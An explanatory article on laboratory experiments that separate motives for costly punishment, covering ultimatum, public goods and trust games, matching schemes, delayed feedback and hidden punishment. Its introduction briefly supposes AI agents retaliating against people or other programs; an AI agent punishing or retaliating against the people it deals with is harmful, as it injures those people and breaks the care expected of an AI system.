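# How experiments separate the motives for costly punishment, in people and in AI agents

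## The motives for costly punishment and why ordinary games mix them

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another's. For example, a customer might spend an evening writing to head office to get a rude clerk into trouble. Economists and psychologists study costly punishment with simple laboratory games, in which a few people, usually anonymous to one another, earn money that depends on the choices they make. Many players pay to punish, including people who know they will never meet the other player again.

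Why people pay to punish others is less clear. They may want to change how someone behaves, take revenge for a wrong, close a gap in earnings or show their anger. Knowing the motive helps predict when they will stop. Someone who punishes to deter has no reason to continue once punishment can't change anyone's behavior, but someone who wants revenge still does. The same question arises about AI agents (programs built on language models that act on their own over many steps) when one retaliates against a person or another program.

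Laboratory games probably exaggerate how often people punish. In their review of the evidence, *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out that players have few other options, whereas people elsewhere can walk away, withhold help or seek compensation for the victim. Games are still useful for studying motives because the experimenter controls what each player knows and can do.

### Three games

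In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum, say 100 points, with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer as little as possible. People have not behaved this way in experiments, starting with the first, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) puts the average offer at around 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and reports that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several pooled analyses, in which the mean offer is 41.5 per cent, the mean lowest acceptable offer is 27.1 per cent, and responders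 refuse 16 per cent of offers.

The public goods game is played by a group instead of a pair. Each member can keep some money or put it into a common project that pays everyone, whether or not they contributed. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) reasoned that people hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others hold back, so contributors might pay to punish free-riders. They therefore added a second stage in which players can spend money to reduce one another's earnings.

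Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, used a small version with three players and a yes-or-no choice. The payoffs work as if each player held 20 tokens, and every 20 invested paid 12 tokens to each of the three. An investor therefore loses 8 tokens by investing, but each player earns 36 if everyone invests and 20 if nobody does. If two invest and the third does not, the investors earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. In one condition, each token that an investor then spends on punishment takes 2.5 from the free-rider, so spending 4 tokens takes away 10 and leaves the investor with 20 and the free-rider with 34.

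The taking game is the simplest of the three. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) includes a version in which one player starts with 70 pence and the other with 50. The second player may take 20 pence from the first, which leaves the first with 50 and the second with 70. The first may then pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the second player's money, which leaves both with 40.

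The punisher pays a fee, here 10 pence, and the target loses a fine, here 30 pence. The ratio between them determines whether punishing changes the gap between the two players. With these amounts the victim catches up, and both players end on 40 pence. If the fine were only 10 pence, she would end on 40 and the taker on 60, still 20 pence apart. In the ultimatum game, the offer sets both amounts. Refusing 20 out of 100 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, while refusing 40 costs the responder 40 and the proposer 60.

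In all these examples the punisher is a victim, so the punishment is second-party. In third-party punishment, an unharmed observer pays to punish. Claessens and colleagues also ran a third-party version, in which a player holding £1.00 watches a second player take 20 pence from a third and can buy the same 30-pence fine.

### What each motive should respond to

Deterrence is punishing to change future behaviour, either the offender's (special deterrence) or that of others who learn of the punishment (general deterrence). It can work only if the people it is meant to influence know about the punishment and have a later chance to act differently. Someone who punishes only to deter therefore has no reason to pay for a punishment that neither the offender nor anyone else will find out about.

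Retribution is wanting the offender to be worse off because of what he did, whether or not he or anyone else ever learns of the punishment. It depends on intention, because if a computer or a throw of dice produced the same bad outcome, there is nobody to retaliate against. Raihani and Bshary note that a punisher who wants to deter also has reason to consider intentions, since someone who meant harm is more likely to do it again. A punisher who forgives accidents could therefore have either motive, and to tell which, the experimenter must also vary whether the target knows about the punishment.

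Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, called "disadvantageous" when one has less than the other and "advantageous" when one has more. Its best-known formula comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player with only this motive cares about relative payoffs, regardless of whether a thief or a lottery put her behind. She will not pay a fee as large as the fine, because the gap would not change.

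Spite is wanting another person to be worse off, whatever that person did. Falk and colleagues write it as a utility function *U*ᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), where the πs are the players' payoffs. Player *i*'s utility rises with her own payoff (∂*U*ᵢ/∂πᵢ > 0) and falls as anyone else's rises (∂*U*ᵢ/∂πⱼ < 0), however the money is distributed. In a narrower form, she cares about her lead, πᵢ − πⱼ, so she too has no reason to pay a fee that equals the fine, since her lead would stay the same. The category matters because in some societies, according to Raihani and Bshary, players punish cooperators as often as defectors, or almost as often.

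The remaining motive is expressive, a wish to show or voice a reaction, either to the offender or simply by acting on it. A chance to speak should affect how much people punish for this reason, since someone who pays to punish because she has no other way to object may keep her money once she can send a note. Whether the offender knows he was punished also matters if she wants him to hear her, but not if acting on the feeling is enough.

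### One refusal and five explanations

Take a responder who refuses 20 points out of 100. Each of the five motives accounts for what she did.

| Motive | Why refuse 20 out of 100? | What should weaken this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The proposer learns that low offers fail, and offers more in future | No later meeting, or a proposer who never learns of the refusal |
| Retribution | He chose to keep 80, and now he loses it | Chance or a computer picks the split |
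| Inequity aversion | A gap of 60 points becomes a gap of zero | A refusal that cannot narrow the gap |
| Expressive motive | Refusing is the only reply the rules allow | A free message to the proposer |
| Spite | Giving up 20 points destroys 80 of his | A smaller loss to him for each point given up |

Economists call this an identification problem: the observed choice fits several explanations, and more observations of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Schank and Miller describe a refusal rate that falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, with responders turning down most of the stingiest offers and hardly any that reach an equal split. Even this whole pattern is little help, because all five motives would produce a decline. When the offer rises from 20 to 40 points, the gap between the players shrinks from 60 points to 20, and the proposer has done less to resent,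 to protest at or to correct. Spite also becomes more expensive, because the responder gives up two thirds of a point for every point destroyed, instead of a quarter. *The Demand for Punishment*, an experiment on paying to punish free-riders, shows that people punish less when it costs more, just as they buy less of an ordinary good when its price rises.

Deterrence could still be a motive in the basic ultimatum game, even though it is a one-shot game, played once with a given partner and with no later meeting in the experiment. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) observe in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* that a person who learns in the laboratory that someone has punished him may behave better outside it. A responder who rejects an offer could be paying for that improvement.

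The other two games also mix the motives. A player who is cheated loses money and ends up with less than the cheat. Claessens and colleagues add that the usual fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 3 makes the motives harder to separate, because a single payment can then harm the cheat in return, deter him from cheating again and close the gap between the two players. In the earlier example, the fine that took the taker from 70 pence to 40 made him suffer for his theft and also left him with the same amount as his victim.

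Experiments can separate these motives by changing one fact about the situation, keeping the rest the same and seeing whether punishment falls. This is difficult because one change in the rules can easily alter two facts. Hiding the punishment from its target removes the chance to deter them, but also the chance to communicate with them. In an impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses their own share while the proposer keeps theirs, so refusing no longer hurts the proposer, but it also leaves the responder further behind.

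### Motives, functions and two kinds of retaliation

A motive is what moves a person at the moment of choice. The function of a behaviour is the effect that explains why evolution favoured it, and the person need not have that effect in mind. Anger can deter others even if the angry person doesn't intend it to. *To Blame or to Forgive?* (2015) treats vengeance this way, as a state of mind that also lowers the risk of future exploitation by penalising exploiters. According to *When Punishment Pays* (2013), natural selection has given people reward systems that make punishing an essentially emotional response, so they may punish in a one-shot game even when it loses them money.

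The distinction between the motive for punishment and its function is easier to see in animals. Raihani and Bshary describe cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. Males punish female partners who cheat a client that the pair are cleaning together. We can ask whether this makes the females behave better without assuming that the males intend it to. They also argue that punishment could have a function other than improving behaviour, because when competition is local, harming a rival can benefit the punisher even if the rival never changes. Experiments like those described here test motives. If people punish in secret, that is evidence against deterrence as their aim, but it leaves open whether the urge to punish evolved because it deters.

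*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) uses a related distinction, taken from the economist Joel Sobel, for reciprocity in general. Reciprocity is intrinsic when another person's unkindness makes someone want to be unkind in return. It is instrumental when someone gives something up now to gain more from later dealings, which a perfectly selfish person might also do.

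Retaliation is strategic if it depends on the agent's belief that it will influence someone's later behaviour. It is intrinsic if it persists when the agent believes it can't influence anyone, and still depends on what the target did. The second condition excludes spite and inequity aversion, which can also persist without any prospect of influence but would lead the agent to punish a player who had done nothing just as readily. Neither definition depends on function, so retaliation out of anger counts as intrinsic even if anger evolved as a deterrent. Because both definitions refer only to beliefs and conduct, experimenters can apply them to AI agents as well as to people.

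The same agent can punish for both intrinsic and strategic reasons. Suppose a victim spends 3 points on punishment when she believes it can influence nobody, and 5 when she believes the offender will learn of it. The 3 points reflect an intrinsic motive if she would not have spent them punishing an innocent player. The 2 extra points may be strategic, but she may also have wanted the offender to know what she thought of him or, as Crockett and colleagues suggest, to hurt his feelings as well as reduce his earnings.

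Players' beliefs are a difficulty because experimenters can set the rules but not how players interpret them. Cabral and colleagues warn that players may bring habits from everyday life, where people do meet again, into a game where they will not. Some players also doubt the set-up. Only 62 per cent of participants in the taking games of Claessens and colleagues said they believed that their decisions had real consequences for others.

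### Choosing in advance, and why not simply ask

To find out whether punishment depends on what the target did, an experimenter needs to know how the same person responds to good and bad treatment. Experimenters usually use the strategy method, in which each player chooses a response in advance to every move the other player could make, and the response to the actual move takes effect. In an ultimatum game with 100 points and offers in steps of 10, a responder accepts or rejects each of eleven possible offers. Güth and Kocher describe a shortcut in which she states only her minimum acceptable offer. This assumes that anyone who would accept 30 would also accept 40. Most responders are consistent in this way, though a few reject offers of more than half.

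The strategy method is most useful for studying responses to rare events. By Schank and Miller's figures, fewer than 4 per cent of ultimatum offers are a tenth of the sum or less, so an experimenter who waited for real ones would need a great many proposers. But people may react less strongly to an insult they only imagine. Falk and colleagues checked this by running their game with and without the strategy method, using different participants. Roughly 70 per cent of investors punished free-riders in either case, but the punishment was almost twice as heavy when players were responding to a decision someone had actually made. Comparing conditions that all use the strategy method therefore seems safe enough, but it seems less safe to treat the amounts as what people would pay to punish a real decision.

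After participants had made all their punishment decisions, Crockett and colleagues asked them for their reasons. On a five-point scale, participants rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at 1.75. Participants who rated deterrence higher also spent more on punishment that the target would learn about, relative to punishment that he would not (a correlation of .417). Ratings of retribution had almost no correlation with what people did (.017). People may lack insight into this motive, or they may not want to admit to it.

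Claessens and colleagues are more hopeful about self-reports. They found that people's stated reasons matched their choices for several motives, including enforcing a norm and making payoffs equal. They found no clear match for deterrence or revenge, but only 15 of their 2,010 participants fitted the deterrent pattern exactly and only 11 fitted the revenge pattern, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

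## Taking away future encounters

Experimenters can remove a punisher's chance to gain from a reformed partner by never pairing her with the offender again. They can do this in several ways, some of which still leave her a small hope of gaining something in the laboratory.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a punisher could still gain in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The same group plays every round | A better-behaved partner in the next round |
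| Strangers | A computer draws new groups every round | Another meeting with the offender, though neither would know it |
| Perfect strangers | No two players meet more than once | Better behaviour that spreads from player to player until it reaches her |
| Last round of a repeated game | Everyone knows that the game ends after this round | Nothing, although earlier rounds may affect what she does |
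| Single one-shot game | The group meets once and plays one round | Nothing |

### Partners and strangers

Fehr and Gächter compared partners with strangers at the University of Zurich in 1996. Their 112 students played the public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 tokens and ten cost 30.

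| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Strangers punished one another, which they would not have done if they cared only about money. They also contributed about three times as much when punishment was possible as when it was not. For each token a player contributed below the average of the others, he received about 0.24 more punishment points among strangers and about 0.42 more among partners.

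The steeper rise among partners could be a sign of deterrence, since partners had more to gain if a free-rider reformed. But keeping a group together also changes what its members expect of each other. Some 57 per cent of partners' contributions were within two tokens of the average of the other members, compared with 26 per cent among strangers. Partners had developed a common standard, so a low contribution may have looked more like a breach of an agreement.

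Strangers could also meet again. Fehr and Gächter report that, with 24 people in a session, a player had almost no chance of being in the same group of four in the next round. Her chance of meeting one particular free-rider again was much higher, at 3 in 23, or 13 per cent, in each round. Over nine more rounds, she had about a 72 per cent chance of meeting him at least once. She wouldn't recognise him, but she would still benefit if he had learned to contribute.

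Strangers still had a weak selfish reason to punish, because free-riders seemed to learn from it. In 78 per cent of the 368 cases in which strangers punished someone who had contributed less than the full amount, that person gave more in the next round, and the average increase was 3.8 tokens. If a punisher in the first round caused the whole of this increase and it lasted to the end, she could expect to get back about 1.8 tokens (3.8 × 0.4 × 9 × 3/23), enough to pay for one punishment point but not two. The expected return shrinks with every round and is zero in the last.

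To remove even this, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions with perfect strangers, which they describe in the longer version of their paper. In each session, 24 people played six rounds with punishment, knowing that they would never meet anyone twice. They punished low contributors as heavily as the ordinary strangers had and contributed only slightly less (the difference was not statistically significant). With 48 participants, Fehr and Gächter could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. In their 2002 follow-up, players again never met more than once. Punishment again supported cooperation, and most of it went to low contributors.

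### The last round

In a repeated game with a known end, the last round tests whether people punish for purely strategic reasons. Punishing then can't improve anyone's later behaviour in the game, so a purely strategic punisher should stop, but many people don't. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) report in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* that nearly a third of the participants in their main condition punished someone even in the last round.

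Punishment in the last round is hard to interpret because players arrive with a history. In round ten, the last of the Zurich experiment, partners and strangers faced the same choices and payoffs, yet partners contributed 50% more than strangers. A player who punishes in round ten may be continuing a routine from earlier rounds, when punishing did bring a return. She may also be punishing more because others are contributing less. Fudenberg and Pathak mention an earlier experiment in which punishment was higher in round ten than in rounds five to nine, but contributions had also fallen sharply in that round.

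A single-round game avoids this problem, but each person makes only one real decision, with no practice. The experimenter therefore needs more participants and can't tell as easily who has misunderstood the rules.

### Delaying the news of punishment

Fudenberg and Pathak kept the repeated rounds but withheld the feedback that punishment needs to work. They compared three explanations for punishing strangers. People might simply have a preference for punishing free-riders. They might treat a one-shot game as if it were repeated, and hope to gain when the offender behaves better. Or they might be altruists who want the offender to behave better toward his next partners. People with either of the last two motives should punish less if the offender will learn of it only later, while people with a stable preference for punishing should punish as much as before.

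In the experiment, 132 people from universities around Boston played in groups of four, with new groups every round and the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return as in Zurich. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. In the "observed" condition, 44 participants learned after every round how much punishment they had received. In the "unobserved" condition, the other 88 learned only the total after ten rounds, so they couldn't tell which rounds it came from. In all but one session, participants then played a second set of ten rounds.

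Delaying the news did not reduce punishment. In an average round, about 35 per cent of participants punished someone in the unobserved condition and 24 per cent in the observed one. (The article's formal statement of this result reverses the direction, but its tables and discussion agree with each other.) Unobserved punishment also depended more on what the target had done. Someone who gave 10 tokens less than the rest of the group lost about 6.6 more tokens to punishment when it was unobserved, compared with 3 when it was observed. In the second set of ten rounds, with no further rounds to follow, between 26 and 36 per cent of participants in each unobserved session still punished in a typical round.

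We should be cautious about the finding that people punished more when news of the punishment was delayed. Fudenberg and Pathak have no explanation for it, and only two of their six sessions were in the observed condition. One of these was held on the same day as the unobserved session with the lowest contributions, and contributions in the two sessions were similar. It's safer to conclude only that the delay didn't reduce punishment, which is already a problem for the strategic and altruistic explanations.

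Participants in the unobserved condition also kept contributing, although they went ten rounds at a time without evidence that anyone was punishing them. They gave about 12 tokens on average, compared with 8 in the observed condition. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that participants correctly expected free-riders to be punished, and that fear of punishment was enough to keep them contributing. The study did not ask participants what they expected, but a questionnaire by Fehr and Gächter makes this plausible, because the people who answered it expected free-riding to make others very angry. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 francs when the others had given 14, 16 and 18. Their anger towards him averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined being the free-rider themselves, they expected the others' anger to average 6.3.

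People in fixed groups have more to gain from teaching someone a lesson, so delayed feedback has a different meaning there. *The joint benefits of observed and unobserved social sanctions*, a Hamburg working paper by Glöckner, Kube and Nicklisch (2014), reports an experiment with delayed feedback in which 92 people in Bonn played ten rounds in 23 fixed groups of four. Some groups could use only punishment with immediate feedback, some could use only punishment that the target would learn about after the last round, and some could use both. The fee and fine were again 1 and 3.

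Players assigned an average of 1.29 punishment points when feedback was immediate and 1.51 when it was delayed. Neither this difference nor the difference in contributions was significant, but with eight groups in one condition and seven in the other, only a large difference would have been detectable. The groups with both options are more informative, because their members could choose. They assigned 0.40 immediate points and 0.28 delayed ones, so offenders couldn't learn from about two fifths of the punishment during the game. These groups also contributed more than the others from the first round on, and Glöckner and colleagues conclude that the threat of later punishment made immediate punishment more effective.

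These choices don't prove that the players wanted retribution. They could have preferred delayed punishment for purely strategic reasons, since a free-rider in a fixed group can't take revenge for a punishment they don't know about.

### Lessons for life outside the laboratory

Crockett and colleagues observed that a punisher in a one-shot game might still hope to improve the offender's behaviour outside the laboratory. This objection also applies to Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, because everyone eventually learned how much punishment they had received. But the punishment would have been a poor lesson, because a free-rider couldn't tell from a ten-round total, delivered after the last round, which contribution had caused offence. If people punished mainly to educate, they should have spent less on punishment that taught so little. Ruling out this motive altogether requires that the target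 never find out about the punishment, as in the hidden condition that Crockett and colleagues used.

*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* addresses the same objection from the punisher's side. The researchers recruited participants through a laboratory in Cologne to play one round of an online public goods game in groups of four. Each player had €4, the experimenters doubled all contributions and shared them equally, and each €1 spent on punishment took €4 from the target. Before the punishment stage, some groups read that they would later find out how each of the other players judged his or her own contribution and what that player would do in a similar game in future. The other groups read that they would not. The researchers reasoned that if people punish to change offenders, they should spend more on punishment when they can see whether it has worked.

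The prospect of this information had no significant effect on punishment among the 203 participants who had understood the game (β = −.035, p = .595). It didn't affect punishment by people with a more prosocial personality either. Participants punished more if they had contributed more than the rest of their group, whether or not they expected to hear back.

This is weak evidence against the wish to educate. About 70 per cent of participants punished nobody, which left little room for a difference between the conditions. More importantly, the offender learned about his fine in both conditions, so someone who wanted to reform him had the same reason to pay whether or not she would see the result. The experiment therefore shows that curiosity about the result doesn't drive punishment, but it can't show whether people punish in the hope of reforming the offender.

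### Audiences

People may also punish to look good. A person who pays to punish a cheat shows that she cares about fairness, which could make others more willing to trust her. She can gain this benefit even if she never meets the cheat again, as long as somebody knows what she did.

In most of these experiments, the other players didn't know who had punished, so a punisher couldn't build a reputation among them. Fehr and Gächter, for example, told each player only the total punishment he had received, not who had assigned it or how much anyone else had received. But in an ordinary anonymous experiment, the experimenter is still an audience, because he has the data and pays the players. To remove that audience, he has to arrange payments so that he can't link a decision to a person.

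Some people may act as if they are being watched even when they are anonymous. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, cite experiments in which anonymous players cooperated more after seeing stylised eyes or faces, although they knew nobody was watching. The evidence concerns cooperation, not punishment, but it fits Cabral and colleagues' warning that players may bring everyday habits into the laboratory.

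### Habits from repeated life

Krasnow and colleagues turn this worry into a theory of third-party punishment. They argue that our ancestors lived in small groups, where a man who mistreated someone else might well mistreat you next, so punishing him early could protect you. A mind that evolved under these conditions may still punish mistreatment in an anonymous laboratory game, where doing so has no use. They compare this to sexual arousal, which evolved to promote reproduction but doesn't disappear when people know that a partner is using contraception.

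Two experiments tested the idea. In the first, with 119 people, a "dictator" divided $10 between himself and a recipient. A third player had $5 and could spend it to reduce what the dictator kept, by 20 per cent for each dollar spent. Dictators also made a series of choices, such as whether to keep $10 or give someone else $20, which measured how much they valued the recipient and how much they valued the third player. The third player guessed these choices and earned money for correct guesses.

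Dictators who gave less to the recipient also valued the third player less (a correlation of .43). Third players seemed to know this, since their guesses about how much the dictator valued them nearly matched their guesses about how much he valued the recipient. The less they thought he valued them, the more they punished him.

The second experiment, with 395 people online, separated the dictator's treatment of the punisher from his treatment of others. In one condition, punishers learned how he had treated two other people, and his treatment of each affected punishment about equally. In another, they learned how he had treated one other person and the punishers themselves. His treatment of the punisher then had about seven times as large an effect as his treatment of the other person, which no longer had a statistically significant effect.

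Krasnow and colleagues conclude that third-party punishment exists to protect the punisher, not to uphold society's rules. They accept that people probably sometimes punish to advertise their fairness, but someone with that aim should have punished a dictator who treated her well and another person badly, and few people did. Their evidence is less useful for choosing between deterrence and retribution. Someone who wants to avenge a wrong will probably care more about one done to her than about one done to a stranger, so retribution also predicts the main result of the second experiment.

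Punishing out of such an evolved habit still counts as intrinsic retaliation if the punisher knows that she will never meet the dictator again. (Some economists similarly treat anger as a commitment that makes threats credible, because an angry person will carry them out even at a loss.) If the punisher half believes that they will meet again, some of her punishment may be strategic.

Experiments can test for this second possibility. Fudenberg and Pathak argue that people should confuse a one-shot game with a repeated one less often when the difference is more obvious. Taking away the feedback made it more obvious that punishment couldn't benefit the punisher, yet punishment didn't fall. But they admit that if people's mistakes can change freely from one set of rules to another, both the theory of mistaken habits and the theory of a taste for punishment can fit any result. The objection is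 therefore persuasive only if its supporters say in advance when the habit should weaken.

### Counter-punishment

Players in repeated games can also have a strategic reason not to punish, because the target may retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis extended Fehr and Gächter's game with a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell steadily among both partners and strangers, at about the same rate as in a game without punishment.

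*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reviews Nikiforakis's study and later experiments. In Nikiforakis's study, players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, and the threat of retaliation made people less willing to punish free-riders. In another team's one-shot game, one player could take money from a second, and a third could punish the taker. Third players punished much less when the taker could retaliate. People were also much less willing to punish when players kept the same identification number from round to round, which allowed feuds to continue.

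Comparing a repeated game with a one-shot game can hide strategic behaviour, because future encounters can give a player reasons both to punish more and to punish less. Suppose a player would spend 3 tokens on punishment out of anger alone. In a repeated game, she would add 2 tokens to deter future offences, but fear of revenge makes her hold back 2. She spends 3 tokens in both games, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that she isn't strategic. If her fear were stronger, she would punish less in the repeated game, and the result would look like evidence against deterrence.

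Counter-punishment doesn't always damage cooperation. Andrighetto and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 students in Valencia, who played 30 rounds in fixed groups with fixed identification numbers. They did not find lower cooperation than in earlier experiments without counter-punishment. They suggest that the fixed numbers may be one reason, since players could follow each other's behaviour over time. But this comparison is between separate experiments, and it covers only contributions, so fear of revenge could still affect who punishes and how much.

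Leaving out the extra stage doesn't remove revenge entirely. When Fehr and Gächter asked why some high contributors were punished, one explanation was "blind revenge", in which players fined in one round assumed that the cooperators were responsible and fined cooperators in the next, without knowing who had fined them.

### Matching, horizon, anonymity and feedback

The cleanest design is a single round with one group. If the experiment needs more rounds, the next best choice is perfect-stranger matching, in which no two players meet twice. This uses up participants quickly. Each round in a group of four uses up three of a player's possible partners, so 24 people can play at most seven rounds. With ordinary random matching, the instructions should give the correct probability of meeting the same person again. Fudenberg and Pathak's instructions used an example with 32 players and gave the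 chance of meeting a particular person in the next round as 1 in 32. With groups of four, the chance is 3 in 31, about three times as high.

Players also need to know which round is the last and whether anything comes after it. Fehr and Gächter announced ten rounds and mentioned the second part of the session only when these were over, so players in the first part had no reason to act with the second in mind. But people who have had one surprise may expect another, which makes the last round of the second part a less reliable test.

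Players can be anonymous to each other and to the experimenter. Fehr and Gächter listed contributions in a random order each round, so that even players who stayed in the same group couldn't track one another from round to round. A punisher therefore couldn't wait for a particular offender, and the offender couldn't build a reputation. Fixed identification numbers are more like ordinary life, but they allow reputations and feuds, so they suit a study of strategic punishment better than a test for intrinsic retaliation.

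Finally, the experimenter must decide when and how much the target learns about the punishment. The punisher has to know this before she decides, because her motive depends on what she expects the target to learn. The best time to check that she has understood is right after her decision, before she sees any results. The Cologne researchers asked only at the end, when 28 people in the group without feedback and 4 in the group with it answered wrongly. By then the researchers couldn't tell whether these people had misunderstood the rules when they punished or became confused later.

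## Hiding the punishment from the person punished

A player who pays to punish a stranger she will never meet again can still let him know that somebody objected to what he did, because he finds less money in his envelope than he expected. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, argued that all the earlier evidence for retribution had this weakness, because the punisher would pay whether she wanted the wrongdoer to be worse off or wanted him to know that she disapproved or that he had broken a rule.

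Experiments can rule out some motives by hiding the punishment from its target. If a punisher pays to punish someone who she knows will never find out, she can't be trying to teach him anything or send him a message.

### A bonus the target doesn't know about

The simplest way to hide a fine is to take it from money that the target doesn't know he is due. In the first of three studies, Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked 74 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine a game with two strangers. The first stranger receives $2. The second may destroy some or all of it, but gains nothing by doing so. The participant then chooses how much she and the second stranger will get: $4 each, $3 for her and $1 for him, or $2 for her and nothing for him. To punish him, she would give up $1 to take away $3, or $2 to take away $4.

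Some participants read that the offender knew about the possible bonus and would know if they had reduced it. The rest read that he didn't know about the bonus and would never find out. Punishment did not differ between the two groups, so the second study, with 41 people, used only the secret version. It also changed the amounts so that all three players would have $2 if the offender destroyed as much as he could. Taking money from him would then make the outcome less equal, giving participants who disliked inequality a reason not to punish.

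The third study used real money and had 180 participants. One player was due 20 tokens, worth 12 cents each, and a second player could destroy up to 10 of them. For each choice the second player might make, a third player decided in advance whether to cut the second player's own payment of 10 tokens to 5 or to nothing. Some of these punishers read that the second player was expecting the payment and would notice a deduction, while others read that the second player wasn't expecting any tokens. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the second player wouldn't find out.

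So people will punish in secret, but these studies don't show that they will pay to do it. Punishing was free in the second and third studies, and the cost was imaginary in the first. The real-money comparison was also small. The researchers randomly divided the 180 participants among five conditions, only two of which involved a decision to punish. If the groups were roughly equal, about 70 people made that decision, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect of secrecy.

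### Open and hidden punishment in a trust game

Crockett and colleagues charged people money to punish in a game with three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander start with 5 Swiss francs each.

1. They can entrust their money to the trustee, and the experimenters multiply it on the way. If the multiplier is 4, each 5 francs becomes 20, and the trustee holds 40.
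2. The trustee decides whether to return 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the money that came from one of the two. A computer decides how much goes back to the other.
3. The punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it on reducing the trustee's payoff. Each franc spent takes away 2.

The punisher is a victim when the trustee decides what to return to them (second-party punishment) and an observer when the trustee decides what to return to the bystander (third-party punishment). Earlier comparisons used two players for the first kind and three for the second, which is a problem because people may punish differently in front of an audience. This design always uses three players.

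The researchers then varied what the trustee learned. In the open condition, he received a written message about whether the punisher had punished him. In the hidden condition, he lost the same money but received no message. In a further set of games, called the computer control, a computer set both transfers, so the punisher faced the same amounts but the trustee wasn't responsible for them.

The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, and each played 54 one-shot games against different people. The researchers had collected the trustees' and bystanders' decisions in advance, so they could show every punisher the same games without inventing opponents. At the end they drew one of the 54 games for each punisher and paid everyone in it accordingly. The trustee's money came by post, and if the game was open, it came with a letter revealing the punishment.

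Only the game drawn for payment counted, so spending the full 5 francs in one game cost a punisher about 9 centimes on average. A careful player should still treat each game as if it were the one drawn, but people may spend a little more freely this way than when they make a single decision and pay for it at once.

### Keeping the payoff uninformative

Leaving out the letter isn't enough to hide the punishment if the trustee can work it out from his payment. Crockett and colleagues prevented this by not telling trustees how much money they had received or how much the computer had returned. Trustees knew only that the multiplier could be any whole number from 2 to 6. Consider a trustee who returned nothing to the punisher and ends up with 20 francs. Under these rules, he could have got there in several ways:

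| Multiplier | Trustee receives | Computer returns to bystander | Lost to punishment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the first case nobody punished him, and in the other two he suffered the heaviest punishment available. He can't tell which happened.

In this design, a suspicious trustee could infer from a very low payoff that he had been punished. If the computer returns at most half of the bystander's share, a trustee who kept all of the punisher's money ends up with at least 15 francs unless somebody punishes him. With a multiplier of 2, the heaviest punishment could leave him with as little as 5. Anyone who copies this design could keep the punishment hidden by limiting the fine so that it never takes the trustee below 15 francs.

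Even then, a low payoff may make a trustee suspect that punishment is more likely. This suspicion matters less than it seems, because the test concerns the punisher's motive, which depends on what the punisher expects the trustee to learn.

### What each motive predicts

Crockett and colleagues predicted how three kinds of motive would affect spending. Each prediction compares unfair transfers, where nothing comes back, with fair ones.

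| Motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More for unfair transfers | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | More for unfair transfers | More for unfair transfers | No difference |
| Payoff-based motives, such as inequity aversion and spite | More for unfair transfers | More for unfair transfers | More for unfair transfers |

All three predict the same result when punishment is open. Hiding the punishment removes deterrence, and letting the computer choose removes retribution as well.

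The prediction for spite is debatable. Someone who wants others to be worse off regardless of how they behave might spend as much on punishment after a fair transfer as after an unfair one. But that person would also punish a trustee equally whether the trustee kept the money on purpose or a computer kept it for him, so the control still works.

### What the punishers did

Victims and observers both secretly punished unfair transfers. The table gives effect sizes for the amount spent as Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

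| Effect on the amount spent | Victims | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Fair or unfair transfer, when punishment is open | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Fair or unfair transfer, when punishment is hidden | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Extra effect of unfairness when the trustee chose the transfer, hidden punishment only | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The result for observers (0.47) is the weakest of these and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052). When Crockett and colleagues looked at whether observers punished at all, instead of how much they spent, the effect of unfairness in the hidden condition was clearer (*d* = 0.56, p = .017).

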